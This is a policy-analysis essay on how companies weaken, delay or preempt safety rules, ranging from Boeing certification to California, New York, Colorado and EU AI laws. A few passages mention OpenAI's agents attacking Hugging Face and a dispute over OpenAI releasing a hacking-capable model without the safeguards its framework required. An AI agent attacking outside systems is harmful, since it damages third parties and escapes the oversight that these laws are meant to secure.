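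In December 2020 Congress set penalties for hiding critical safety information and required the FAA to approve the people in Boeing's certification unit. The same law gave Boeing two years to certify any further models without a modern cockpit alerting system. Boeing missed the deadline for two versions of the MAX, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements, using a large spending bill as it had for the swaps amendment. The FAA took back the final inspection of individual planes after the crashes, but in September 2025 it returned part of this work to Boeing.

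American air travel became much safer while manufacturers were doing many of their own checks, so delegation does not always lead to disaster. Kamarck, who set up a federal commission on aviation safety in 1996, recalls that ten years later a newspaper credited its reforms with part of the improvement. Delegation failed with the MAX because the FAA no longer knew enough to notice what Boeing had left out.

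Veto points and sunk costs did not protect the rule here, because weakening it did not require repeal. The law still required planes to be certified, but the certification work moved to the company. The case supports the view that a rule keeps its substance only if the regulator can check what it approves.

### How four cases can mislead

These cases are famous because something went badly wrong. Researchers rarely write about a rule that worked without incident for forty years. Patashnik and Zelizer repeat a similar criticism of research on policy feedback, which has tended to focus on laws where feedback appeared. Such research can show how feedback works but not how often it occurs.

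The conclusions drawn from earlier regulation depend as much on which rule is examined as on which industry. Macartney, Howarth and James (2020), in *Bank Power and Public Policy since the Financial Crisis*, describe a very mixed record for the banks. The United States banned banks from trading for their own profit, while large banks and national governments blocked a similar European plan. The EU capped bankers' bonuses, while American regulators made little progress on pay. American regulators therefore look tougher than European ones if only the trading rules are compared, but weaker if only the pay rules are.

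The four cases are also not fully independent. Two come from the same financial crisis, and three are American. The table compares only four cases on five questions, so several explanations will fit it equally well. The UK might have kept its capital rules because of an independent regulator, because of the LIBOR scandal, or because its banks had lost so much money, and three other cases are too few to tell which. The much larger samples in Freitas-Groff and in Djankov and colleagues reduce this problem, but they record whether a policy passed or survived and contain little information about how well it was enforced.

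The answer can also depend on when a researcher checks. In early 2018, delegated certification looked like a success that had saved the government money during the safest period in the history of American aviation. But the 737 MAX, which had fatal crashes in October 2018 and March 2019, had then been in service for less than a year.

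## How AI safety rules are rewritten before they take effect

Most changes to the first frontier AI laws came while legislators and governors were still negotiating the text, whereas Congress weakened Dodd-Frank after it had become law. Legislators may have made a given change because companies pressed for it, because the original wording was faulty, or because the sponsor needed votes or a governor's signature, and more than one of these reasons can apply. Comparing drafts with companies' letters can show that a change matched what a company wanted, but not that the company caused it, because a legislator can agree with a company for her own reasons.

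### California's three texts

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. Newsom vetoed a much-amended version that September and signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, a year later. The table draws on successive texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and on the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

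| | SB 1047, passed by the Senate | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10^26 operations; heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Main duty | Show that the model lacks hazardous abilities or adopt a safety plan; do not start training if an unreasonable risk remains | Take reasonable care; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
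| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing agency, overseen by a new board | Existing emergency services office receives reports |
| Outside audit | "As appropriate" | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's development cost, then 30% | 10% of its computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

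SB 53's penalties are much smaller. For a model that cost $200 million in computing to train, the vetoed bill would have allowed penalties of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold.

But the attorney general can seek that $1 million whenever a large developer ignores its own framework, even if nobody has been harmed. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), he could have sought a civil penalty over a developer's safety duties only if there was actual harm or an imminent risk, although he could have asked a court to order compliance sooner.

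Some amendments to SB 1047 made it stricter. The Senate's version largely left outside audits to the developer's judgement. In June an Assembly committee proposed requiring them from 2028, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), and the final bill brought the date forward to 2026. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, developers would also have had to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions, instead of sending them only to the regulator.

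### What Anthropic asked for

In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it did not support SB 1047 but would if they made all the changes it wanted. Its letter lets readers check one company's requests against the results.

| Anthropic's request | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | Granted, but another agency took over some of its powers | No new regulator |
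| Before any harm, enforce only against missing, ignored or dishonest safety plans and imminent risks | Mostly granted | Penalties for missing, ignored or dishonest documents |
| Consider the quality of the plan when deciding liability after a catastrophe | Granted | No such rule |
| 15 days to report incidents | Refused | Granted, except for imminent threats |
| No customer checks by cloud providers | Refused | No such checks |
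| No whistleblower duties for contractors | Partly granted | No such duties |

In August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company thought the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs but was not certain.

The removal of the Frontier Model Division is probably the clearest case of successful pressure. Anthropic asked for it in July and Wiener agreed in August, though other critics had also complained about the new bureaucracy. Anthropic argued that officials who had never built a frontier model would be setting standards for a field without established best practices. Even Anthropic had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied the policy to a product. This is a real difficulty, but a state that never sets up a specialist regulator will keep relying on companies' knowledge.

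Faulty drafting better explains some other changes. SB 1047 had required developers to specify their tests before a training run that might last months, and Anthropic pointed out that nobody could do this completely. The August version instead had them record the tests before release. Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. Developers cannot foresee everything a model might do, so there was a good reason for this change, but it also made the duty easier to meet.

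The change in coverage is harder to classify. The Senate's version included models that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, even if they had needed less computing power. In June, legislators dropped this clause and added the $100 million minimum. The changes reassured start-ups and made it easier for developers to know in advance whether the law applied. They also meant that the bill would not keep covering the same level of ability as training became more efficient.

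The need for a majority explains little about why the bill was amended. The Senate had already passed the stricter version almost unanimously. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records that the amended version passed the Assembly by 48 to 16, with 41 votes needed, and the Senate by 30 to 9, with 21 needed. Some members may have made their votes conditional on the amendments, but Newsom's signature was harder to get, and overriding a veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill received.

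The amendments did not win over the bill's prominent critics either. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" with how the bill worked.

### The price of a signature

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. The next law, SB 53, kept the same compute threshold and added a revenue threshold for its main duties. If he had mainly wanted to correct the flaw he named, the new law should have covered more models.

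After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency about safety practices, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 follows these recommendations closely, so the need for the governor's approval best explains the bill's general shape. It explains the lack of an audit requirement less well, because the report also stressed the value of outside evaluations.

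Legislators made further cuts to SB 53 in September 2025, days before the session ended. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed protections for contractors who blow the whistle. They also kept companies' risk assessments of internally used models from the public. The July version would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer, but the final law does not.

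The 90% cut to the penalty probably came from company pressure or legislators' wish to secure the governor's signature, since it did not correct a technical flaw. These two explanations can't be separated using the drafts alone, because companies were also lobbying the governor. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three days after the amendments. TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce were still listed as opponents the day after that, so the cuts had not won their support.

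### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it, which they did in 2026.

| | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as finally enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Main duties for frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
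| Main duty | Adopt a safety plan; do not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Hochul asked for the changes after technology companies and trade groups lobbied against the bill. She first proposed replacing most of it with language from SB 53. The sponsors, Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, kept the 72-hour deadline and got the new office added.

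Hochul wanted a common standard with California, a reasonable aim because a company can then write one set of documents for both states. California could also have moved towards New York, but its law, SB 53, was already in place, so the milder text became the model. A company that had helped to weaken SB 53 therefore benefited again in New York without having to win every argument a second time.

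The final act kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which casts doubt on the idea that developers need 15 days. Even Leading the Future supports the act. However, the 72 hours begin only once the developer has determined that an incident occurred, so a slow internal investigation can delay the report.

### The European code of practice

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but the Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet them. Independent experts published three drafts of the code between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025.

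Birhane and colleagues complain that human rights protections became optional, and the changes to how the code treats discrimination fit that complaint. The first draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that makers of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they might consider. The final code tells them to consider fundamental rights when they look for risks, but only four risks always require a full assessment: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

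Developers had wanted a narrower list, and Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that developers had better access to the drafting than civil society did. There was also a legal argument for the change, since discrimination depends largely on how a business uses a model, which other parts of the act address. But the act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, which supports the critics. No parliament voted on the code, so the need for a majority can't explain the change. Pressure from developers and legal judgement are both plausible explanations.

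The code's rules on catastrophic risk were weakened less. Developers must use outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. Even with these important exceptions, the code is stricter than SB 53 on this point.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. It must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

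### Weak rules or barriers to rivals?

Critics accuse AI companies of two opposite kinds of regulatory capture. The AI Now Institute points out that companies spent 2023 calling for regulation and then fought SB 1047, a narrow bill, "with all their might". In this view, companies want rules that require little of them. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* instead describes large companies writing regulation whose "well-meaning guardrails" also "double as moats" against competitors.

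A rule protects large companies if complying costs small ones nearly as much. If compliance cost every developer $5 million a year, it would take 0.05% of a company's revenue if that revenue were $10 billion, 1% if it were $500 million and 10% if it were $50 million. A rule that applied to all three companies would hurt the smallest most, but SB 53 exempts it from the main duties. It would still have to publish a shorter report and disclose serious incidents if it had trained a model above the compute threshold, but few companies that small can afford to train one.

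SB 1047 had no revenue threshold, so a start-up with no sales would have had the full set of duties if it had raised enough money for one very expensive training run. If large developers had mainly wanted protection from such rivals, they should have preferred SB 1047 to SB 53. Instead, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic supported it hesitantly but endorsed the milder SB 53. Trade associations representing the largest technology companies opposed both bills.

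The EU case fits the theory no better. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act makes no exception for companies with low revenue. Mistral, a much smaller company than Meta, still signed the code. It may have signed because the code was a cheap way to prove compliance, so its signature does not show that the rules themselves cost it little.

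Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that SB 1047 would put "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in the way of a competitive industry. The firm's start-ups might have suffered if investors had feared that the law would expand, but that argument concerns future rules and could apply to almost any law.

There is more evidence for the charge that companies obtain weak rules. Supporters of SB 53 described its requirements as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". At least one developer, Anthropic, asked in its letter for several of the provisions that ended up in the law. This partly meets Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, because it establishes intent and a change in the direction the company wanted. It doesn't establish that the requests caused the changes, or that the stricter versions would have served the public better.

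In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic also warned that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval, so it asked for stronger incentives, such as greater liability for catastrophes. SB 53 makes companies keep their promises but has no comparable incentive to make those promises demanding. A company that wanted only the weakest possible rule would have had little reason to raise this problem, though Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though the bill did not solve it.

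This looks like, at most, what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, because SB 53 still leaves the public better off than having no law. It gives the public a right to see companies' safety frameworks and penalises companies that break them. The stricter SB 1047 was vetoed, so the public gained nothing from it.

### Safety plans as legal shields

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue more broadly that companies can avoid or redirect regulation by using technologies that look protective. A company might, for example, train a model on synthetic data and then argue that privacy law does not apply. Companies can also use evaluations and alignment techniques, which try to make a model behave as its developer intends, to persuade officials to rely on voluntary standards that the industry controls. Even if a technique works as claimed, the company gains influence because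 officials start to treat it as a substitute for public oversight.

Some bills would have let developers use safety plans or certificates as legal protection. The AI Now Institute describes SB 813, a 2025 California proposal, as letting companies certify their own models as safe and use the certificate to avoid liability. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety plan and met certain other conditions. The protection could therefore cover harms caused by carelessness.

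Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of the company's plan and how faithfully the company had followed it, though neither factor would have been decisive. A poor plan could therefore have counted against a developer, whereas the Illinois bill would give credit for publishing one.

This is also the best reply to Yew and Judge. Regulators need evaluations and safety plans too, and nobody can enforce a limit on dangerous abilities without some way to measure them. Whether these tools weaken oversight depends on how the law uses them and who checks them. Yew and Judge are right that a technique's purpose does not determine its political effect, but a company's interest in avoiding regulation does not make its safety work useless either.

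The AI Now Institute adds that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms. Politicians have limited time, but they can address both. In the autumn that he signed SB 53, Newsom also signed a law on companion chatbots that includes protections for children.

### Compliance so far

Large developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, published frameworks to comply with SB 53 around the time it took effect in January 2026. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the law, made the first public accusation of a violation. It alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group read the company's framework as requiring extra safeguards for any such model. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, but conceded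 that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The dispute points to a weakness in a law that holds companies to their own promises. A company takes a greater legal risk by writing a precise framework, because a vague one is harder to break. But without SB 53, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a voluntary commitment.

Enforcement also needs staff. While the bill was pending, California's Department of Justice estimated that enforcing it would take eight people and about $2 million a year, and said it could not do this without additional funding. Bonta's suit over the attack on Hugging Face seeks remedies that SB 53 does not offer, so general laws may matter more than SB 53 once an incident has caused serious damage.

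The public cannot yet judge how well incident reporting works. California's emergency services office does not have to publish its first summary until January 2027, and the summary will combine reports and remove companies' names. New York's law takes effect that same month, so it has no record of compliance yet.

The European Commission promised to be lenient during the code's first year with signatories making an honest effort to follow it. The Commission's power to fine them began only after that, so their conduct in the first year is weak evidence of how companies will behave when they can be fined for a breach.

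## Delay and repeal of AI laws already passed

A company that loses the argument over a law's text can still ask the legislature to postpone it. A delay is easier to win than repeal because the company only has to persuade legislators that businesses are not ready, whereas repeal means persuading them, including some who voted for the law, that it was a mistake. A legislator can also vote for a delay and still tell voters that she supports the law, and few voters will notice a change of date.

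Delay can also make repeal more likely later, because it discourages companies from spending on compliance. Suppose preparing for a law costs a company $10 million if it starts early and $14 million if it waits and has to rush. If it waits and the legislature repeals the law first, it spends nothing. The company should therefore wait if it puts the chance of the law taking effect below 10/14, or about 71%.

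A postponement can push expectations below that level. Companies that prepared early then regret it, so fewer will prepare early next time. When the new deadline approaches, the industry can truthfully say that most businesses are still not ready, and repeal would save them nearly all their compliance costs. Citibank was in this position when Congress changed the Dodd-Frank swaps rule.

### Colorado's AI Act

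Colorado's 2024 act covered "high-risk" AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists other duties, including impact assessments, a risk-management programme and detailed notices to consumers.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), he asked legislators to revisit it in 2025, before its February 2026 effective date. A month after signing, he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, publicly promised to revise it, which gave companies a good reason to wait before complying.

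Technology companies, start-up founders and venture capitalists campaigned for changes, warning that the act would drive start-ups away from Colorado. The legislature could not agree on amendments in its regular 2025 session. Polis called a special session that August. Several competing bills failed, and legislators changed only the act's start date, moving it to 30 June 2026.

Government Technology reported that public interest groups complained the delay would reward the "intransigence" of business groups in the negotiations. They had a point, because businesses that dislike the existing law have much less reason to compromise if failed talks lead to a delay than if the law takes effect.

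The five-month delay moved the act's effective date from near the start of the legislature's 2026 session to after its end, so legislators had a whole session to replace the act before anyone had to obey it. In October 2025 Polis set up a task force where technology companies, business groups, progressive organisations and unions worked out the terms of a new bill, according to ArcaMax.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original act in April 2026. Weiser then confirmed he would not enforce it that summer while the new law was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May, less than seven weeks before the act was due to take effect, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it.

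| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "High-risk" AI systems | Automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers |
| Reasonable care to avoid discrimination | Required | Not required |
| Yearly impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Telling consumers about the system | Required | Required |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
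| Starting date | 1 February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its results. The privacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), objects that legislators removed many important safety and testing requirements. EPIC's description is closer to the legal text. Consumers can still learn that an automated tool influenced a decision, but the state's AI law no longer requires the company to look for discrimination before it happens. The replacement is still stricter than the law in most states, and violations can cost up to $20,000 each, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

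Rodriguez told CBS News (2026) that his original act was "pretty aggressive". He may have changed his mind on the merits, or he may have been making the best of a defeat.

Governor Polis's doubts and the long campaign by business, both dating from 2024, explain the repeal better than the EU's decision to delay its own AI Act or the xAI lawsuit. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says that worries about overregulation prompted the task force, and gives the EU's May 2026 agreement on the delay as one sign of them. Polis had set up the task force seven months before that agreement, which might have reassured legislators before the final vote but cannot have started the process. The xAI lawsuit also came after the task force had been working for months.

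Businesses are now trying to postpone the replacement too. Weiser's department published draft rules on 6 October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that duties under the rules begin at least twelve months after the final version appears. Crenshaw complained, fairly, that businesses would otherwise see the final rules only shortly before they had to follow them, and that the department had not published an estimate of the costs. Crenshaw also suggested starting with the most important duties and phasing in the rest, which would protect consumers better than delaying all of them for a year.

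Weiser offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. This may not reassure companies for long. Jena Griswold won the November election to succeed him, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*, and she will decide how to enforce the law. The xAI case could also delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). As of December 2026, more than two and a half years after Polis signed the first act, no company had yet had to comply with either version.

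### The EU's digital omnibus

The EU's AI Act places its longest list of duties on high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The duties were scheduled to start in August 2026 for the first group and in August 2027 for the second.

In July 2025 the heads of 46 European companies and associations, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act. They wanted the pause to cover both the duties on high-risk systems and those on general-purpose models, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* notes that large American technology companies had done most of the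 lobbying against the act until then.

The next day a Commission spokesman replied, "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period" (IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*). But a month earlier the Commission had said it was open to a pause if the tools companies needed to comply were late, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws.

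*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) delayed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have started. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, sixteen months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for products, twelve months later than planned.

### The case for delay

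The best argument for postponement was that the technical standards were not ready. Without an official standard, a company has to decide for itself, for example, what level of accuracy is acceptable, and may have to redo the work when the standard appears. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a paper by a digital industry trade association, reported in February that only a few standards would be available by mid-2026 and that several would not be ready until late 2026 or 2027. It added that companies usually need at least twelve months to put a new standard into practice.

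National governments were also late. They had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the act, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). If the duties had started on time, a company might have faced an active regulator in some countries but not in others.

This is a strong case for some delay, but the Commission did little to show that sixteen months was the right length. Niestadt (2026) notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the Commission skipped a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". The Commission estimated that the new dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Without an impact assessment, legislators could not compare these savings with the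 harm that the duties might have prevented during the delay.

In the Commission's consultation, small businesses, which usually have the most trouble with compliance, called for more guidance and support tools, and not all of them asked for a change in the law. Several business representatives wanted new dates, but campaign groups and members of the public disputed the need for them.

Delaying the law because standards are missing also creates a bad incentive. Companies' specialists help write the standards, and they have less reason to hurry if every company gets a postponement when the standards are late. There is no good evidence that they worked slowly on purpose, and DIGITALEUROPE attributes the delay to the novelty and complexity of the subject. But the regulation only requires the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time. If these are late again in 2027, companies can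 make the same argument for another delay.

### More than a change of date

The delay will permanently exempt some products. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company can therefore keep selling new copies of a recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 without meeting the requirements. The original act similarly exempted systems sold before August 2026, so the postponement adds another sixteen months of products. Many software tools will lose the exemption because companies redesign them often, but the rule also gives companies a reason to put off major redesigns. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

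DIGITALEUROPE wanted legislators to separate "the clock from the content" by passing the delay quickly and then taking their time over deeper changes to the act. It feared that the approaching deadline would otherwise force them to accept a modest reform to get the delay. This suggests that the association saw postponement as a first step. It also shows that a deadline can work against business, because companies that wanted a bigger reform could not hold out for it without risking the delay.

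Industry got only part of what it wanted in the final regulation. CCIA's European branch asked for fixed dates, rather than dates tied to the arrival of standards as the Commission had planned, and got them. It also asked for existing AI systems to have twelve extra months to start marking the content they generate. The Commission had proposed six, and legislators allowed four. Reopening a law also gives its supporters a chance to strengthen it. In this case, legislators banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and gave the Commission's AI Office power to inspect some companies' premises.

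### Why general-purpose models kept their date

The omnibus did not delay the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies in many industries, including manufacturers | A much smaller group of model developers |
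| Guide to compliance | Standards, mostly unfinished | Code of practice, published July 2025 |
| Main enforcer | National authorities | The Commission's AI Office |
| Duties start | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 |
| Fines possible | Once the duties start | From August 2026 |

Readiness explains much of the difference. The Commission could organise the code of practice itself, while the standards depended on outside bodies and most enforcement depended on 27 governments. The code appeared before the duties began, though only by three weeks, as King & Spalding notes. But readiness is partly a result of political choices. The Commission's own guidance for high-risk systems was also late, so it helped create the case for the delay it proposed.

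Structural power is another possible explanation. The high-risk duties affect manufacturers, banks and employers across Europe, and national governments depend on their investment, whereas most leading developers of general-purpose models are American. This explanation also fits the outcome, and the two are hard to separate because the duties that affected the most companies were also the least ready. Mistral's experience is weak evidence against the structural explanation. European politicians treat the company as a national champion, yet it failed to get its duties as a model developer paused and signed the code soon afterwards.

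Pressure from Washington does not explain the difference well. Vice President JD Vance attacked the EU's "excessive" regulation in February 2025, and American technology companies had lobbied against the act. If the EU had mainly wanted to satisfy either, it would likely have relaxed the duties on general-purpose models first. American pressure may still have made European officials keener to simplify their laws in general.

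The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents cannot explain the choice either, because it became public in late July 2026, after legislators had approved the omnibus. The timing of the Commission's proposal did matter, because developers of general-purpose models had already done much of the work of complying when it proposed the delay in November 2025. A pause would have saved them less than it would have saved companies still waiting for the high-risk duties.

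The two sets of rules were also treated more alike than their dates suggest. The original act gave developers of general-purpose models a year in which the Commission could not fine them, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This gradual start meant there was less need to postpone the rules for general-purpose models.

The Commission can now order a developer to make changes, but the unit that holds this and its other new powers had only 36 staff when they took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. The omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the yearly budget. A small budget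 could therefore weaken enforcement without another delay, and it would attract even less attention than a delay would.

### The 2023 executive order

Opponents of a rule do not need to delay it if they can revoke it immediately. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued on 30 October 2023, gave instructions to federal agencies and did not need a vote in Congress, so the next president could revoke it alone. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in an order that also revoked many of Biden's other orders (Federal Register, 2025).

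The Republican Party had promised the revocation in its 2024 platform, so it was not a case of quiet politics, and the change of president is the most obvious explanation. Industry may have contributed to the promise, since Andreessen and Horowitz gave Biden's AI policy as one reason for supporting Trump.

Biden's order imposed one important duty on frontier developers. Under the Defense Production Act, a company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. This duty lapsed after the order was revoked, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*. The department had proposed a permanent reporting regulation in September 2024 but had not finalized it. A final regulation would have stayed in force until officials repealed it through a formal process.

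Much of the rest lasted longer. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed another order, also in the Federal Register (2025), which told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. The results varied:

- The White House budget office replaced its guidance on how agencies use and buy AI in April 2025. The new version kept each agency's chief AI officer and the public lists of how agencies use AI.
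- The National Institute of Standards and Technology continued its work on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.
- The AI Safety Institute had a separate legal foundation, as The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* points out, and continued under its new name.
- Trump initially kept an order on AI infrastructure that Biden had issued in January 2025, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, but revoked it that July.

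The parts that survived mostly helped the government use AI itself or offered companies voluntary guidance. Agencies had reported more than 1,700 uses of AI by the end of 2024, up from 757 a year earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*, and they needed some rules for those uses under any president. No comparable group inside the government used the reporting duty, and developers had no reason to defend it.

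The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, which Trump's officials threatened to use against Anthropic a year later. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations also remains in law because California put it into SB 53, a state law that a president cannot revoke by executive order.

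## The attempt to override US state AI laws

Congress, unlike the president, can override a state law, because the Constitution places valid federal law above conflicting state laws. From 2025, the Trump administration and much of the AI industry pressed Congress to override state AI laws, but it had not done so by early December 2026.

Companies have good reason to prefer one decision in Washington to many in the states. Suppose 20 states each consider a strict AI bill and the industry has a 95% chance of stopping each one. If the outcomes are independent, it has only a 36% chance of stopping all 20. A defeat in one state can matter beyond that state, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country and other states may copy the law, as New York copied much of SB 53. Companies also have many bills to track. According to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced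 in state legislatures in 2025.

The effect of preemption on an existing state law depends on the form of preemption. The table uses a hypothetical example in which a state law requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and a federal law gives them seven days.

| | What happens to the state law | What a developer in that state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | The state keeps it but cannot enforce it for a set period | Nothing, unless Congress has also passed a federal duty |
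| Full preemption | The federal law displaces it | Report within seven days |
| Floor preemption | It stands, because it is stricter than the federal law | Report within 72 hours |

If the state allowed 15 days instead, its law would have no force in any of the three cases. A floor also extends the federal duty to states without their own law, so it can add to companies' obligations without removing the strictest ones.

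### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed the Republicans' budget bill by one vote. Its Section 43201(c) would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI, and Congress had no federal safety law to replace them.

A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 of the 100 votes. But each provision must affect federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband grants. Democrats could not stop the moratorium alone, because Republicans held 53 seats and could lose three votes and still win with the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

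The moratorium's opponents therefore needed Republicans, and many of their Republican allies were in state government. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to Congress against it, as did a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee feared it would block state laws that protect children online or stop companies from imitating musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws. Within about a day she decided the exceptions were too weak and backed an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July.

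The margin of the vote makes the rejection of the moratorium look clearer than it was. Even Cruz voted for removal, because the deal had collapsed and he had nothing to gain from losing in a tiny minority. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote "a clear rejection" of the moratorium. The moratorium did lack a majority, but we cannot tell from this vote how many senators would oppose a milder version.

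Republican leaders in the House tried again in November, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill. Trump endorsed the idea a day after the first reports (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). On 26 November a group of House members wrote to the leaders of both parties to oppose it (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Congress passed the defence bill without preemption.

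The same method had worked for Citigroup's swaps amendment in 2014, but few people outside banking cared about swaps. Preemption threatened the powers of every governor and state legislature, and they had been alert to it since the summer.

### Executive Order 14365

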